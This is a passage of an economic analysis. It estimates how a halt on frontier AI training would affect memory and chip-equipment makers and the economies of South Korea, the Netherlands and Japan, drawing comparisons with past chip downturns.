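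The two Korean companies make about three-quarters of the world's DRAM and more than half of its flash memory, according to *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia. AMRO projected that Micron would have 20 to 25 per cent of HBM capacity, which leaves most of the rest to the Korean companies.

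### How lost orders become lower prices

A fall in AI orders would reduce memory makers' HBM sales volumes first and memory prices later. SK Hynix has already agreed its main HBM prices for 2027, so its customers would first save money by buying less. The company could then switch many of the spare wafers back to ordinary memory within a few quarters, which would lower prices for every buyer.

Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers, 80 for ordinary memory and 20 for HBM. An ordinary wafer brings in $100 and an HBM wafer $80. A halt removes half the HBM orders, and the makers switch the ten spare wafers to ordinary memory. Suppose buyers take about 0.5 per cent more memory for each 1 per cent cut in its price.

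| Stage | Revenue per ordinary wafer | Total revenue | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | $100 | $9,600 | |
| Half of HBM orders disappear | $100 | $8,800 | −8% |
| Ten spare wafers make ordinary memory | $79 | $7,911 | −18% |
| AI data centres also cut demand for ordinary memory by a tenth of the total | $64 | $6,560 | −32% |

The lost HBM orders cost $800. The ten spare wafers would have earned $1,000 at the old price of ordinary memory, but the price falls by $21 on each of 90 wafers, which costs almost $1,900, more than twice the original loss. The last row matters because AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory, and a halt that slowed data centre construction would reduce those orders too.

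The industry as a whole would do better to leave the ten wafers idle. But a company with a third of the capacity would take in about 4 per cent more from ordinary memory by using its own spare wafers, whatever the other two did, so each company has a reason to add to the surplus. SK Hynix says it will guard against oversupply by constructing new factory buildings early but installing machines only as demand requires. This would limit new capacity but not remove the existing surplus.

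The result depends heavily on how buyers respond to lower prices. AMRO describes demand from data centres, consumer electronics and electric cars as highly sensitive to price. If buyers bought 2 per cent more memory for each 1 per cent price cut, the ten spare wafers would lower the price by only 6 per cent, and total revenue would fall by just 3 per cent. Phone and PC makers might well buy much more at first, since today's prices have forced them to economise. However, AMRO also notes that memory prices have fallen by 40 to 60 per cent in past downturns, which suggests that buyers usually respond too slowly to absorb a surplus.

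The present shortage would cushion a fall in HBM orders. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年，明年资本开支将“大幅增加*). Some customers are asking for stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, to equip more processors with the same amount of memory. If all this demand were real, HBM orders could halve without leaving any capacity idle. But some requests are probably inflated, as at TSMC, and customers would trim them quickly if they expected plenty of memory next year.

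If inference kept growing as planned after a broad halt, memory prices would probably fall only slightly. If AI use only doubled in the first year, prices would be quite likely to fall by 40 per cent or more, because chip purchases would be 69 per cent below plan while new memory factories were still opening.

SK Hynix could stay profitable even after a severe fall in prices. Its costs in the third quarter were about 21 trillion won. If its prices fell by 40 per cent and its volumes and costs stayed the same, its operating profit would halve to 41 trillion won. If prices fell by 60 per cent, its operating profit would be 21 trillion won, almost half of its reduced revenue.

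### How much the supply agreements protect

Memory makers used to sell on short contracts. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told an investor forum in August that even the "long-term" contracts had lasted only twelve months and were effectively handshake agreements. In 2026 all three big makers began signing supply agreements that usually last five years.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
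|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 10 customers signed, 10 in talks | 14 customers signed | 16 agreements by June |
| Share of capacity | Target of 60–70% in 2030 | Over 50% in 2027 and 2028 | About 60% |
| Price terms | Floor for standard products | Agreed range | Mostly a floor and a ceiling |
| Money held as security | Prepayments | Deposits | $22 billion, later $32 billion |
| Buyer must pay for memory it refuses | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

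The share of Samsung's capacity under long-term agreements is easy to overstate, because its plan to cover 60 to 70 per cent is for 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*. Han (2026), in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*, cites supply-chain sources who thought in September that both Korean companies had already reserved about 70 per cent, but SK Hynix claims only that it has passed half. SK Hynix also describes its DRAM and HBM as practically sold out until 2029, but that includes memory that customers are still negotiating to buy, and a halt could end those talks at no cost to the customer.

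Micron's contracts have the most clearly binding terms. They are "take-or-pay", so a customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the memory, and Mehrotra says they contain no exit clause. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reports that 14 of the 16 agreements guarantee a minimum of about $100 billion. The security behind the contracts had grown to $32 billion by November, according to *Micron-Chef* (Seyfferth, 2026).

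The $100 billion comes to $20 billion a year over five years. SK Hynix, which is larger than Micron, now takes in more than that every month. Minimum payments can therefore keep a memory maker solvent, but they would provide far less than its current revenue. However, Mehrotra said that Micron's gross margin at the floor prices would be far above the peak of any earlier cycle.

Samsung and SK Hynix hold prepayments or deposits, but 박's comparison lists a take-or-pay clause only for Micron. If the Korean contracts have no such clause, a customer that abandoned its contract might lose little more than its deposit. By August, Samsung had collected only about a quarter of its agreed prepayments.

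The agreements also protect volume better than price. Companies renegotiate prices every year or half-year, within unpublished limits. If the price of half of SK Hynix's output fell to a floor 20 per cent below the current price, and the price of the other half fell by 50 per cent, the company's average price would fall by 35 per cent. Customers who had to accept memory they no longer needed might also resell it or buy less elsewhere, which would push the uncontracted price down further.

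A government halt might release buyers from their contracts, depending on clauses that the companies keep private. Commercial contracts often excuse a party that a government order prevents from meeting its obligations. A ban on training would not stop a cloud company from receiving memory, paying for it or using it for inference, so the company would have a weak case for being excused. The case would be stronger if governments capped the output of AI chips, as Scher and colleagues' draft allows, because the buyer might then have no legal way to use the memory in new AI systems.

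A supplier may decide not to enforce a contract against a customer it hopes to keep. There is a recent precedent in the Korean battery industry. *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가…AI가 바꾼 메모리 공급계약* (박, 2026) reports that LG Energy Solution ended a battery contract with Ford worth 9.6 trillion won and another worth 3.9 trillion won. Demand for electric cars had slowed, and the American government had withdrawn support for them.

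Roh Geun-chang, an analyst at Hyundai Motor Securities, considers memory safer because it depends on large technology companies' long-term investment plans rather than on consumer sentiment. That is reasonable for an ordinary slowdown, but a halt would be a policy change, like the end of the American tax credits for electric cars, and would make cloud companies revise those plans. The richest of them could still pay for memory they no longer wanted. An AI developer whose investors had left might not be able to, and Korean industry observers think OpenAI and Anthropic may be among the customers negotiating with Samsung. 이데일리's *수익 안정성 높이는 메모리칩 5년 계약…AI수요 꺾일 땐 변수로[이슈포커스]* (2026) warned that the five-year contracts could create uncertainty if AI demand fell.

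### Chips in South Korea's exports

South Korea exported $121.64 billion of goods in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Chips accounted for $62.98 billion of this, or 51.8 per cent, up from 24.4 per cent of exports in 2025. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) reports a further $7.13 billion in computer exports, which had grown fivefold because of demand for flash storage drives in data centres. The country's trade surplus was $48.61 billion, so without chip exports it would have had a deficit.

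Most of the growth in South Korea's chip exports must have come from higher prices. November's exports were worth 3.6 times as much as a year earlier, but factories cannot expand nearly that fast. SK Hynix expects the volume of DRAM sold worldwide to grow by about 25 per cent in 2027. If Korean chip volumes grew by 25 per cent over the past year, the average price almost tripled, partly because companies sold a larger share of expensive products.

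Memory made up about two-thirds of South Korea's chip exports between 2019 and 2024, according to AMRO. At that share, November's memory exports were worth $42 billion. A price fall of 40 to 60 per cent would cut them by $17 billion to $25 billion a month, or $200 billion to $300 billion a year. Memory's share is probably higher now, which would increase the loss, but price floors would reduce it. Even after a 60 per cent fall, chip exports would be more than double their November 2025 level.

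South Korea's exports are about half the size of its economy and passed $1 trillion in the first eleven months of 2026, which suggests a GDP of roughly $2.2 trillion. The loss would equal about 9 to 14 per cent of that. Nearly all of it would be lost Korean income, because a fall in chip prices hardly reduces the cost of making the chips. A broad halt in which AI use doubles would cost Taiwan 6 to 7 per cent of its GDP, but that loss is measured against planned growth, while South Korea's is a fall from the present level.

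### Growth, taxes and the stock market

Much of this loss would appear in profits, bonuses and tax receipts rather than in economic growth figures. Real GDP measures output at constant prices, so it barely changes if factories make the same number of chips and sell them for less. Higher chip prices also add little to real GDP, which helps explain why growth has been modest during such a large export boom. According to Financial News' *AI Semiconductors Break Through the Roof* (2026), Goldman Sachs forecast in May that growth would rise from 1.0 per cent in 2025 to only 2.5 per cent in 2026, although it expected AI-related exports to reach 30 per cent of GDP.

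AMRO estimates that chipmaking and the businesses around it, including materials, machines, logistics and construction, accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of South Korea's GDP in 2025, before most of the price increases. Construction and machinery are the parts most likely to reduce real GDP after a halt, because companies would postpone new factories.

South Korea's government has gained more from the boom than Taiwan's. Its tax revenue rose by about 11 per cent in 2025 and was more than 16 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the column in Free Malaysia Today. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division made a combined operating profit of 189.8 trillion won in the third quarter. If 25 per cent of that went to the government in tax, a halving of their profits would cost it about 24 trillion won ($18 billion) a quarter. Tax credits for new factories probably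 make the actual loss smaller.

Income tax would fall as well, because bonuses depend on profits. SK Hynix pays 10 per cent of its operating profit to its staff. Its profit in the first nine months of 2026 was 181.5 trillion won, so each of its about 35,000 employees would receive roughly 519 million won ($390,000) for that period. Samsung has agreed to give its chip workers shares worth 10.5 per cent of their division's profit. Workers would therefore absorb some of the companies' losses through smaller bonuses, but most would probably keep their jobs as long as the factories stayed busy.

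The smaller bonuses would reduce spending in shops. Retail sales grew by an average of 4 per cent in the first four months of 2026, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2025. In May, a senior policy adviser proposed that the government pay every citizen a dividend from AI infrastructure companies' "excess profits". Such a payment would tie household incomes even more closely to memory prices.

The stock market depends heavily on the same two companies. KOSPI, the main share index, roughly tripled between the start of 2024 and late May 2026. When SK Hynix published its results on 28 October, its shares rose almost 11 per cent and the index rose more than 6 per cent. Households are less exposed than in Taiwan, since shares made up under 6 per cent of the average South Korean's wealth in 2024. At that proportion, a 30 per cent fall in the market would reduce household wealth by less than 2 per cent.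 But individuals bought $33.8 billion of shares in the first five months of 2026, after selling $13.5 billion in 2025, which means many bought at high prices.

South Korea has some ways to limit the damage from a halt. Goldman Sachs expected the Bank of Korea to raise interest rates twice in 2026 because of large inflows of export income, and the bank could reverse those increases after a halt. The won would probably weaken too, which would help other exporters. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* reports that exports other than chips grew by 35 per cent in the year to November. Expensive oil explains part of that growth, however, since sales of refined oil products rose by 87 per cent, while car exports fell by 3 per cent.

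## Chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan

SK Hynix's plan to install machines only as demand requires would move part of the risk of a surplus to the companies that make the machines. Outside the United States, the largest of these are Dutch and Japanese. In a halt, orders for their machines would fall by a larger percentage than chip sales, because chipmakers buy most of their machines to expand.

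### Why machine orders swing more than chip sales

Suppose factories can make 100 AI chips a year and plan to make 170 next year, so they need machines to make another 70. A broad halt that left inference growing as planned would cut chip purchases by 28.5 per cent in the first year. The factories would then need to make only about 122 chips, so they would buy machines for another 22 instead of 70. Chip sales would still be higher than the year before, but machine orders for expansion would be 69 per cent below plan.

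In general, if chip output was going to grow K-fold and demand turns out to be a fraction q below plan, orders for expansion fall by

q × K / (K − 1).

The example uses a K of 1.7, which matches the recent growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending. A narrow halt that left AI use growing as planned would reduce chip purchases by 4.5 per cent and expansion orders by about 11 per cent. Expansion orders fall further when planned growth is slower. At a K of 1.5, a 28.5 per cent shortfall in chip purchases would cut expansion orders by 86 per cent.

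When chip demand is more than 41 per cent below plan, existing factories can meet it and chipmakers stop ordering equipment for expansion. If AI use only doubled in the first year, chip purchases would fall by 53 per cent under a narrow halt and 69 per cent under a broad one, so these orders would stop in both cases.

The fall in orders could be brief if AI use kept growing as planned. In the second year of a broad halt, chip purchases would be 19 per cent below plan. But factories would need to raise output from 122 chips to 234, instead of the planned rise from 170 to 289, so expansion orders would be only about 5 per cent below plan.

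The same effect enlarges booms. If growth in chip output speeds up from 15 to 25 per cent a year, the capacity factories add each year almost doubles. In October 2025 ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect its 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. A year later it expected them to be more than a third higher. Its sales of machines for memory factories are set to grow by over 75 per cent in 2026, while SK Hynix expects the volume of DRAM sold worldwide to grow by about 25 per cent in 2027, when many of those machines will be in use. This comparison is only a rough measure of the effect, because newer memory chips also need more lithography steps.

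### How other chips and other purchases soften the fall

Chip factories also make chips for phones, cars and PCs, but machine makers depend on AI more than its share of factory capacity suggests. Suppose AI chips take up 30 per cent of a chipmaker's capacity, roughly their share of TSMC's revenue, and the chipmaker expects AI output to grow by 70 per cent and other output by 5 per cent. AI then accounts for 86 per cent of the planned expansion. The table shows how a halt would change this chipmaker's machine purchases in the first year if it could move machines freely between AI chips and other chips.

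| Type of halt and growth in AI use | AI chip sales compared with plan | Machines for expansion | Wafers and chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, as planned | −4.5% | −9% | −2% |
| Broad, as planned | −28.5% | −59% | −12% |
| Narrow, twofold | −53% | −100% | −22% |
| Broad, twofold | −69% | −100% | −28% |

Equipment makers would still have other income after a halt, because chipmakers replace worn-out machines, pay for servicing and need new equipment when they move to a more advanced process. TSMC, for example, would still make 2 nanometre phone processors, so it would still buy some of the machines for them. But this income would be less secure if governments also restricted research on chip fabrication, as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft.

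### ASML's sales and orders

The table compares ASML's most recent figures with those for the third quarter of 2025, which come from its results and the *Q3 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call* (2025).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €7.5 billion | €11.7 billion |
| Servicing and upgrades | €2.0 billion | €3.3 billion |
| Net income | €2.1 billion | €5.0 billion |
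| Gross margin | 51.6% | 57.5% |
| Logic and memory shares of machine sales | 65% and 35% | 51% and 49% (second quarter) |

ASML expects sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth quarter and €44 billion to €45 billion for the year (Nordqvist, 2026). Servicing and upgrades made up 28 per cent of third-quarter sales. Servicing should hold up fairly well in a halt, because machines need maintenance as long as they run. Upgrades are more exposed, because a chipmaker with idle machines has no need to speed them up. ASML (2026) attributed the growth in upgrades to customers who would take any increase in productivity they could get.

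With the shift from logic chips, such as processors, to memory, ASML now depends nearly as much on memory makers' plans as on those of TSMC and other logic chipmakers. South Korea was the largest market for its new machines in the third quarter, ahead of Taiwan and China, according to *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (박, 2026). A fall in memory prices would therefore threaten ASML too, because memory makers would lose their reason to build new factories and much of the money to do so.

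China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, although export controls already keep the most advanced machines out of the country. Much of the recent growth there comes from factories that make less advanced logic chips for Chinese customers. A halt would probably affect these orders less than orders from Taiwan and South Korea.

ASML expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) told investors that it planned to raise capacity by around 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and that orders already covered nearly all of them. It had also received a significant number of orders for 2028. A chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine now would probably have to wait until 2028.

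### Whether equipment makers lose first and most

The falls in share prices in September 2026 suggest that investors expected equipment makers to suffer most from a slowdown. But equipment makers' revenue would fall later than chipmakers'. TSMC and SK Hynix would sell fewer chips within a few quarters, while ASML would still be delivering machines ordered a year or more earlier. Makers of packaging machines would probably lose revenue sooner than ASML, because their delivery times are much shorter than those for EUV machines.

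The size of ASML's loss depends on the share of its machines that go to AI-related expansion, a figure it does not report. Assuming the share is three-fifths, these machines made up about €5 billion of the €8.4 billion of machines it sold in the third quarter. If those sales fell by 69 per cent, total revenue would fall by 30 per cent. If they stopped entirely, it would fall by 43 per cent to €6.6 billion a quarter, somewhat below ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

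Profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue. ASML spends about €1.6 billion a quarter on research and administration. If those costs stayed the same and its gross margin held at 57.5 per cent, a 43 per cent fall in revenue would cut quarterly operating profit from about €5.1 billion to €2.2 billion. The gross margin would probably shrink too, because ASML would be spreading the fixed costs of its factories over fewer machines.

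By this estimate, ASML would lose a larger share of its revenue than TSMC, which would lose 22 per cent under a broad halt if AI use doubled. But memory makers could lose more than either company. A 60 per cent fall in memory prices would cut SK Hynix's operating profit by about 75 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for ASML. Equipment makers are therefore likely to lose the largest share of new orders, but not necessarily of profits.

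### How backlogs delay the fall

ASML's backlog (the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered) grew in the first half of 2026. The company did not disclose its size in July, but the 85 EUV machines planned for 2027 would be worth about €17 billion, assuming a price of roughly €200 million each. If a halt began in January 2027 and customers accepted everything they had ordered, it would have little effect on ASML until 2028.

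Customers would probably not accept every machine they had ordered. ASML lists cancelled and delayed orders among the risks to its business. A chipmaker with a half-finished factory would probably take the machines it was about to install and postpone the rest. If customers took only the EUV machines due in the first half of 2027, ASML would deliver about 42 that year, roughly as many as in 2025.

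Customers are more likely to postpone orders than cancel them. No other company sells EUV machines, so a customer that gave up its place in the queue might wait years for another. Customers that have paid a deposit have another reason not to cancel. But a deposit covers only part of the price, and ASML may already have spent it on parts for the postponed machine.

ASML also has customers waiting, and it expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028. If demand were a fifth higher than capacity, it could fall by 17 per cent before any production slots were empty. But Nordqvist points out that interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 is not a sale, and customers can change their forecasts before delivery.

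Those forecasts rest partly on chipmakers' long-term supply agreements. ASML says these agreements give chipmakers the confidence to commit to machines years ahead. ASML's backlog is therefore only about as secure as the agreements.

Deliveries that continue after a halt also make the later fall worse. In the mixed example, the chipmaker has a capacity of 100 and had planned to expand to 124.5. Under a broad halt with AI use growing as planned, it needs only 110. If half of the extra machines arrive anyway, its capacity rises to 112 and it has no reason to buy more that year.

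The delay is risky for ASML because it has to expand before it knows whether demand will last. It is considering a further 30 per cent increase in EUV capacity for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 machines a year, and has since been looking at a larger increase. Its suppliers, such as the German optics maker Zeiss, have to expand too. If ASML then needed parts for only 65 machines, they would, like the machine makers, have more capacity than they needed.

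A halt in 2027 would hurt ASML's plans for 2028 in other ways. ASML has agreed higher prices with its main customers, but 박 reports that most of the increase will take effect from 2028, when the halt would reduce its sales most. ASML also plans to raise the output of its next generation of machines from 230 wafers an hour to 260. Faster machines justify a higher price in a shortage, but in a surplus they let a chipmaker make the same number of chips with 12 per cent fewer machines.

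### Japanese machine makers

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, sells machines that coat, etch and clean wafers. It expects its annual operating profit to grow by nearly 90 per cent, despite growing concern about an AI bubble (Chiang, 2026, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*). Memory makers are among its main customers, as they are for ASML. When it raised its forecast in July, it cited solid demand for memory chips and for advanced-process tools (Chiang, 2026, *Tokyo Electron raises outlook as AI data center spending lifts memory demand*). It also plans to buy back ¥150 billion of its own shares, which would leave it with less cash if orders fell.

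Advantest, which makes testing machines, has raised its forecast twice since the summer. 日本時事新聞's *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高* (2026) reports sales of ¥845 billion between April and September and a forecast of ¥1,863 billion for the year to March 2027. Advantest therefore expects to sell a fifth more in the second half of the year than in the first. It forecasts an operating profit of ¥967 billion, or 52 per cent of sales.

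Advantest probably depends more on AI than Tokyo Electron does. Large AI chips and memory stacks take a long time to test, because one undetected fault can ruin an expensive package. But chipmakers can reuse many testing machines for other products, so a surplus of AI chip testers could also reduce orders for phone and PC chip testers.

Disco makes machines that grind wafers thin and cut them into chips. High-bandwidth memory needs a lot of grinding, so Disco would lose orders if memory makers stopped adding stacking lines. It is partly protected because it also sells grinding wheels and cutting blades, which factories replace as they wear out.

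Smaller companies have also grown with the boom. EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of ¥88.6 billion at Kokusai Electric, which makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers. The company attributed the growth to equipment for both DRAM and logic chips and left its forecast for the year unchanged.

### Materials and flash memory

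A factory that stops expanding buys few new machines, but it still uses wafers, light-sensitive films and chemicals. Sales at Japanese materials suppliers such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco therefore depend on how many chips factories make, not on how fast output grows. In the mixed example, a broad halt with AI use growing as planned would reduce machine orders for expansion by 59 per cent and materials purchases by 12 per cent. Materials suppliers would still sell 10 per cent more than the year before.

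Even if AI use only doubled, the chipmaker would need 11 per cent less material than in the year before the halt. Demand from phones, cars and PCs protects a materials supplier much better than it protects a machine maker, because these products use a lot of chips even when their sales barely grow. The suppliers would have more trouble if they had built plants to meet the expected demand for AI chips.

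This stability also means that materials suppliers gain less from a boom. Sales at Kyocera, which makes ceramic packages for chips, rose by 8.8 per cent between April and September, according to 日本時事新聞's *京セラ、通期売上高予想を2兆1200億円に上方修正 中間期はAI向け部品で増益* (2026). Packages and capacitors for AI data centres contributed to the growth. However, Kyocera is weak evidence for the whole group because it also sells many products unrelated to chips.

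Investors do not always treat materials suppliers as safe. 樊 reported that shares in the French company Soitec, which makes specialised wafers, and the German machine maker Aixtron fell the most in the STOXX Europe 600 on 14 September.

Kioxia is exposed differently because it sells chips, and its profits depend on flash memory prices much as SK Hynix's depend on DRAM prices. If a halt slowed data-centre construction, it would reduce orders for storage drives, and flash prices could then fall for every customer, although inference would still provide some demand.

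Kioxia and its American partner SanDisk are investing more than $31 billion in new flash production. If flash prices fell, they could protect themselves by delaying equipment purchases for the new plants, which would pass part of the loss to suppliers such as Tokyo Electron. Japan would then lose income from both flash memory and equipment.

### What the two countries could lose

ASML's expected sales for 2026 equal 3 to 4 per cent of Dutch GDP, which is roughly €1.2 trillion. Nearly all of these sales are exports. Dutch exports of goods and services equal about four-fifths of GDP, so ASML accounts for 4 to 5 per cent of them.

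Only part of each sale is Dutch income. ASML buys its optics from Germany and many of its light-source parts from the United States, but it keeps a large profit and does much of its research at home. Assuming three-fifths of a machine's price stays in the Netherlands, the country would lose €8 billion to €11 billion, or about 0.7 to 1 per cent of GDP, if ASML lost 30 to 43 per cent of its annual sales. Losses at ASM International and BE Semiconductor would add a little to this, but the total would still be much smaller than the 6 to 7 per cent of GDP that Taiwan could lose under a broad halt if AI use doubled.

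The effect on Dutch public finances would be small too. ASML (2026) reported net income of €5.7 billion for the first half of the year, and the company earned another €5 billion in the third quarter. At its tax rate of about 17 per cent, it would owe just over €2 billion in tax for the nine months, some of it abroad, while the Dutch government spends more than €400 billion a year.

The damage would be much more visible around Eindhoven. About half of ASML's more than 40,000 employees work in the Netherlands, mostly at its headquarters in nearby Veldhoven. Many of its Dutch suppliers are in the same region, which has fewer than a million inhabitants. A supplier that makes parts for one kind of lithography machine would have few other customers. Engineers who lost their jobs could probably find other work more easily than most laid-off workers.

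Japan would probably lose a smaller share of its GDP than the Netherlands, even after adding losses in flash memory and materials. Chipmaking machines make up roughly 4 per cent of Japan's goods exports, and cars about four times as much. If exports of these machines were worth ¥5 trillion a year and fell by 43 per cent, Japan would lose about ¥2.2 trillion in export revenue, equal to 0.3 per cent of its GDP of roughly ¥650 trillion. The loss of income would be smaller, because some of the parts come from abroad.

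Japanese jobs in the industry are also less geographically concentrated. Tokyo Electron has plants from Iwate in the north to Kumamoto in the south, Disco makes machines around Hiroshima, and Kioxia's two main sites are at Yokkaichi and Kitakami. A slump would be serious for some of these places, but no single region dominates the industry in Japan.

The companies therefore have far more to lose than their countries do. If a halt cut sales at ASML or Tokyo Electron by a third, the company's profit could fall by more than a third while national income fell by 1 per cent or less. The gap is narrower in South Korea, because a fall in memory prices could cost the country about a tenth of its GDP.

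## How exporters came through earlier chip downturns

The chip industry has had four serious downturns since 2000. South Korea's annual economic output kept growing through all of them, while Taiwan's shrank in two, by less than 2 per cent each time. Individual companies did much worse, especially in memory chips, where most of the large makers of 2000 have since closed, merged or left the business.

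### The four downturns

The Taiwan row gives the output of its chip industry, which exports most of what it makes. Where a cell has two figures, they are for 2008 and 2009. A single figure for exports or output in the same column covers both years combined.

| | 2001 | 2008–09 | 2018–19 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | End of the dot-com and telecoms boom | Financial crisis | Cloud companies cut memory orders | Phone and PC demand fell after the pandemic |
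| World chip sales | −32% | −2.8%, −10.5% | −12% | −8% |
| World equipment sales | −41% | −31%, −46% | −7% | −1% |
| South Korean chip exports | −45% | −21% | −26% | −24% |
| Taiwanese chip output | −26% | −15% | +2% | −10% |
| South Korean GDP growth, worst year | Over 4% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Taiwanese GDP growth, worst year | −1.9% | −1.6% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Operating result of Hynix (now SK Hynix), worst year | −1.3 trillion won | −1.9 trillion won | +2.7 trillion won | −7.7 trillion won |
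| South Korean chip exports pass their old peak | 2004 | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 |

In the late 1990s, internet start-ups and telephone companies bought servers and network equipment with investors' money until it ran out. The Register (2001) reported in October that the industry's statistics body expected chip sales to fall from $204 billion to $139 billion, more than twice the drop it had forecast earlier. Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* confirms the total and adds that sales levelled off in the fourth quarter after three quarters of double-digit falls.

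Equipment makers lost more, and the buyers who had expanded fastest cut back most. Equipment sales fell 65 per cent in Taiwan and 44 per cent in South Korea, but only 17 per cent in Japan, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). The year before had been the industry's best on record. Annual equipment sales did not exceed that level until 2017, according to SEMI's *2017 equipment and devices revenues shatter records but mixed results for materials*.

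South Korea's DRAM exports fell by 58 per cent to $4.4 billion in 2001, and DRAM's share of its chip exports fell from 40 to 31 per cent (Wang and Sauve, in *South Korea*). These figures imply that total chip exports fell from about $26 billion to $14 billion. Taiwan's chip output fell for the first time (Hsu, in *Taiwan IC industry*). TSMC (2001) reported third-quarter sales 43 per cent lower than a year earlier and net income 94 per cent lower, though it still made a profit. Design & Reuse put TSMC's factory utilisation at about 47 per cent around the end of the year.

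The financial crisis caused a sudden drop in chip sales in late 2008. Space Daily's *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001* (2009) reports that sales fell 2.8 per cent for the year as a whole, but 22 per cent for December. Sales fell another 10.5 per cent in 2009, the first time they had fallen two years running, according to domain-b's *Global semiconductor sales fell 10.5 in 2009* (2010).

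Equipment sales had already dropped by 31 per cent in 2008, and they fell by another 46 per cent in 2009, according to Evertiq's *Sales of semiconductor manufacturing equipment declined 46% in 2009* (2010). That left them 63 per cent below their 2007 level. In late 2009 the industry association SEMI expected sales to grow by 53 per cent in 2010, as Circuits Assembly's *Worldwide semi gear sales to grow 53% in 2010* (2009) reported, but they rose by 148 per cent (SEMI 2011).

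The 2018–19 downturn was mainly a memory slump. Chiemsisoulath explains in an article for AMRO that cloud companies bought large numbers of servers between 2016 and 2018, and by late 2018 they had enough and cut their spending. South Korea's chip exports fell from $126.7 billion in 2018 to $93.9 billion in 2019 (KPMG 2023). World chip sales fell by 12.1 per cent in 2019, but Taiwan's chip output rose by 1.7 per cent, according to Shen, in *Taiwan IC industry output value grows 1.7% in 2019, says TSIA*, because TSMC makes processors rather than memory. Sales of chipmaking equipment fell by 7 per cent (SEMI 2020).

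Weak consumer demand caused the slump of 2022–23. People usually replace computers after four or five years and phones after two or three. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, found that both replacement cycles had reached their low points together, as Asia Business Daily's *KDI "Semiconductor Market Bottom in Q2~Q3, GDP May Drop 1%* reported. South Korea's chip exports in April 2023 were 41 per cent lower than a year earlier. KDI attributed such large swings to the country's reliance on memory chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korea needs to diversify chips portfolio to address industry cycle* (2023). Memory made up 63.8 per cent of South Korea's chip exports but only about 30 per cent of the world market. Memory makers mass-produce a few standard products, while other chipmakers mostly work to customers' orders.

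This time Taiwan suffered too, with exports falling by 16.9 per cent in the first five months of 2023 and first-quarter GDP 3 per cent lower than a year earlier (Biswas 2023). But AI servers brought a quick recovery. *Taiwan's Economy in 2024* (Chiang 2025) reports that growth rose from 1.1 per cent in 2023 to an estimated 4.3 per cent in 2024, as exports of information and communications technology grew by nearly 60 per cent. South Korea's growth rose from 0.9 per cent in the first half of 2023 to 1.8 per cent in the second (AMRO 2024).

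### How the economies absorbed the losses

Taiwan's national accounts for 2001 show which parts of the economy a fall in chip orders affects. The *Annual Report 2001* of Taiwan's central bank, then called the Central Bank of China, breaks down that year's fall in GDP by type of spending.

| Type of spending | Contribution to GDP growth in 2001 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Exports | −4.57 |
| Investment in buildings and machines | −4.34 |
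| Stocks of unsold goods and materials | −0.49 |
| Government consumption | −0.23 |
| Household consumption | +0.82 |
| Fall in imports | +6.90 |
| Total | −1.91 |

The fall in imports offset about three-quarters of the lost exports and investment. Factories that make less need fewer foreign parts, and companies that stop expanding buy fewer foreign machines. Taiwan's goods trade surplus therefore rose by 45 per cent to $20.3 billion in the middle of the slump, and its central bank added $17.4 billion to its foreign reserves. A halt would probably reduce imports in the same way.

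Taiwan's private investment fell by almost 27 per cent in 2001, which hurt the economy nearly as much as the fall in exports. The estimate that a halt in frontier AI training could cost Taiwan 6 to 7 per cent of its GDP leaves out construction, so it may be too low if TSMC postpones many of its new factories.

Public spending helped Taiwan less than the announcements suggested. The Taiwan Stock Exchange describes a government spending programme of NT$810 billion, about 8 per cent of GDP. But government consumption and government investment both fell by about 2 per cent in 2001, so little of the money can have reached the economy that year. Lower interest rates probably did more, and exports began to recover in the second quarter of 2002, according to the Central Bank of China's *Annual Report 2002*.

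Both governments acted faster in 2009. Taiwan gave every resident shopping vouchers worth NT$3,600, and South Korea passed an extra budget with about 28 trillion won in funds and tax relief.

A weaker currency helps chip exporters even though it doesn't make their chips cheaper for foreign buyers. Chips are priced in dollars, so when the won falls, Korean memory makers receive more won for each sale while wages stay the same. Between late 2007 and March 2009, the dollar rose from about 940 won to more than 1,500, which gave Samsung and Hynix a large cost advantage over Japanese competitors, whose currency was rising.

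The weaker won gave South Korean exporters little help in 2001. Hyundai Research Institute's *VIP Millennium Report* (2001) did not expect it to increase exports, because the currencies of South Korea's Asian competitors had fallen further. A weaker currency could again be of little help after a halt in frontier AI training, because the halt would hurt several Asian exporters at once.

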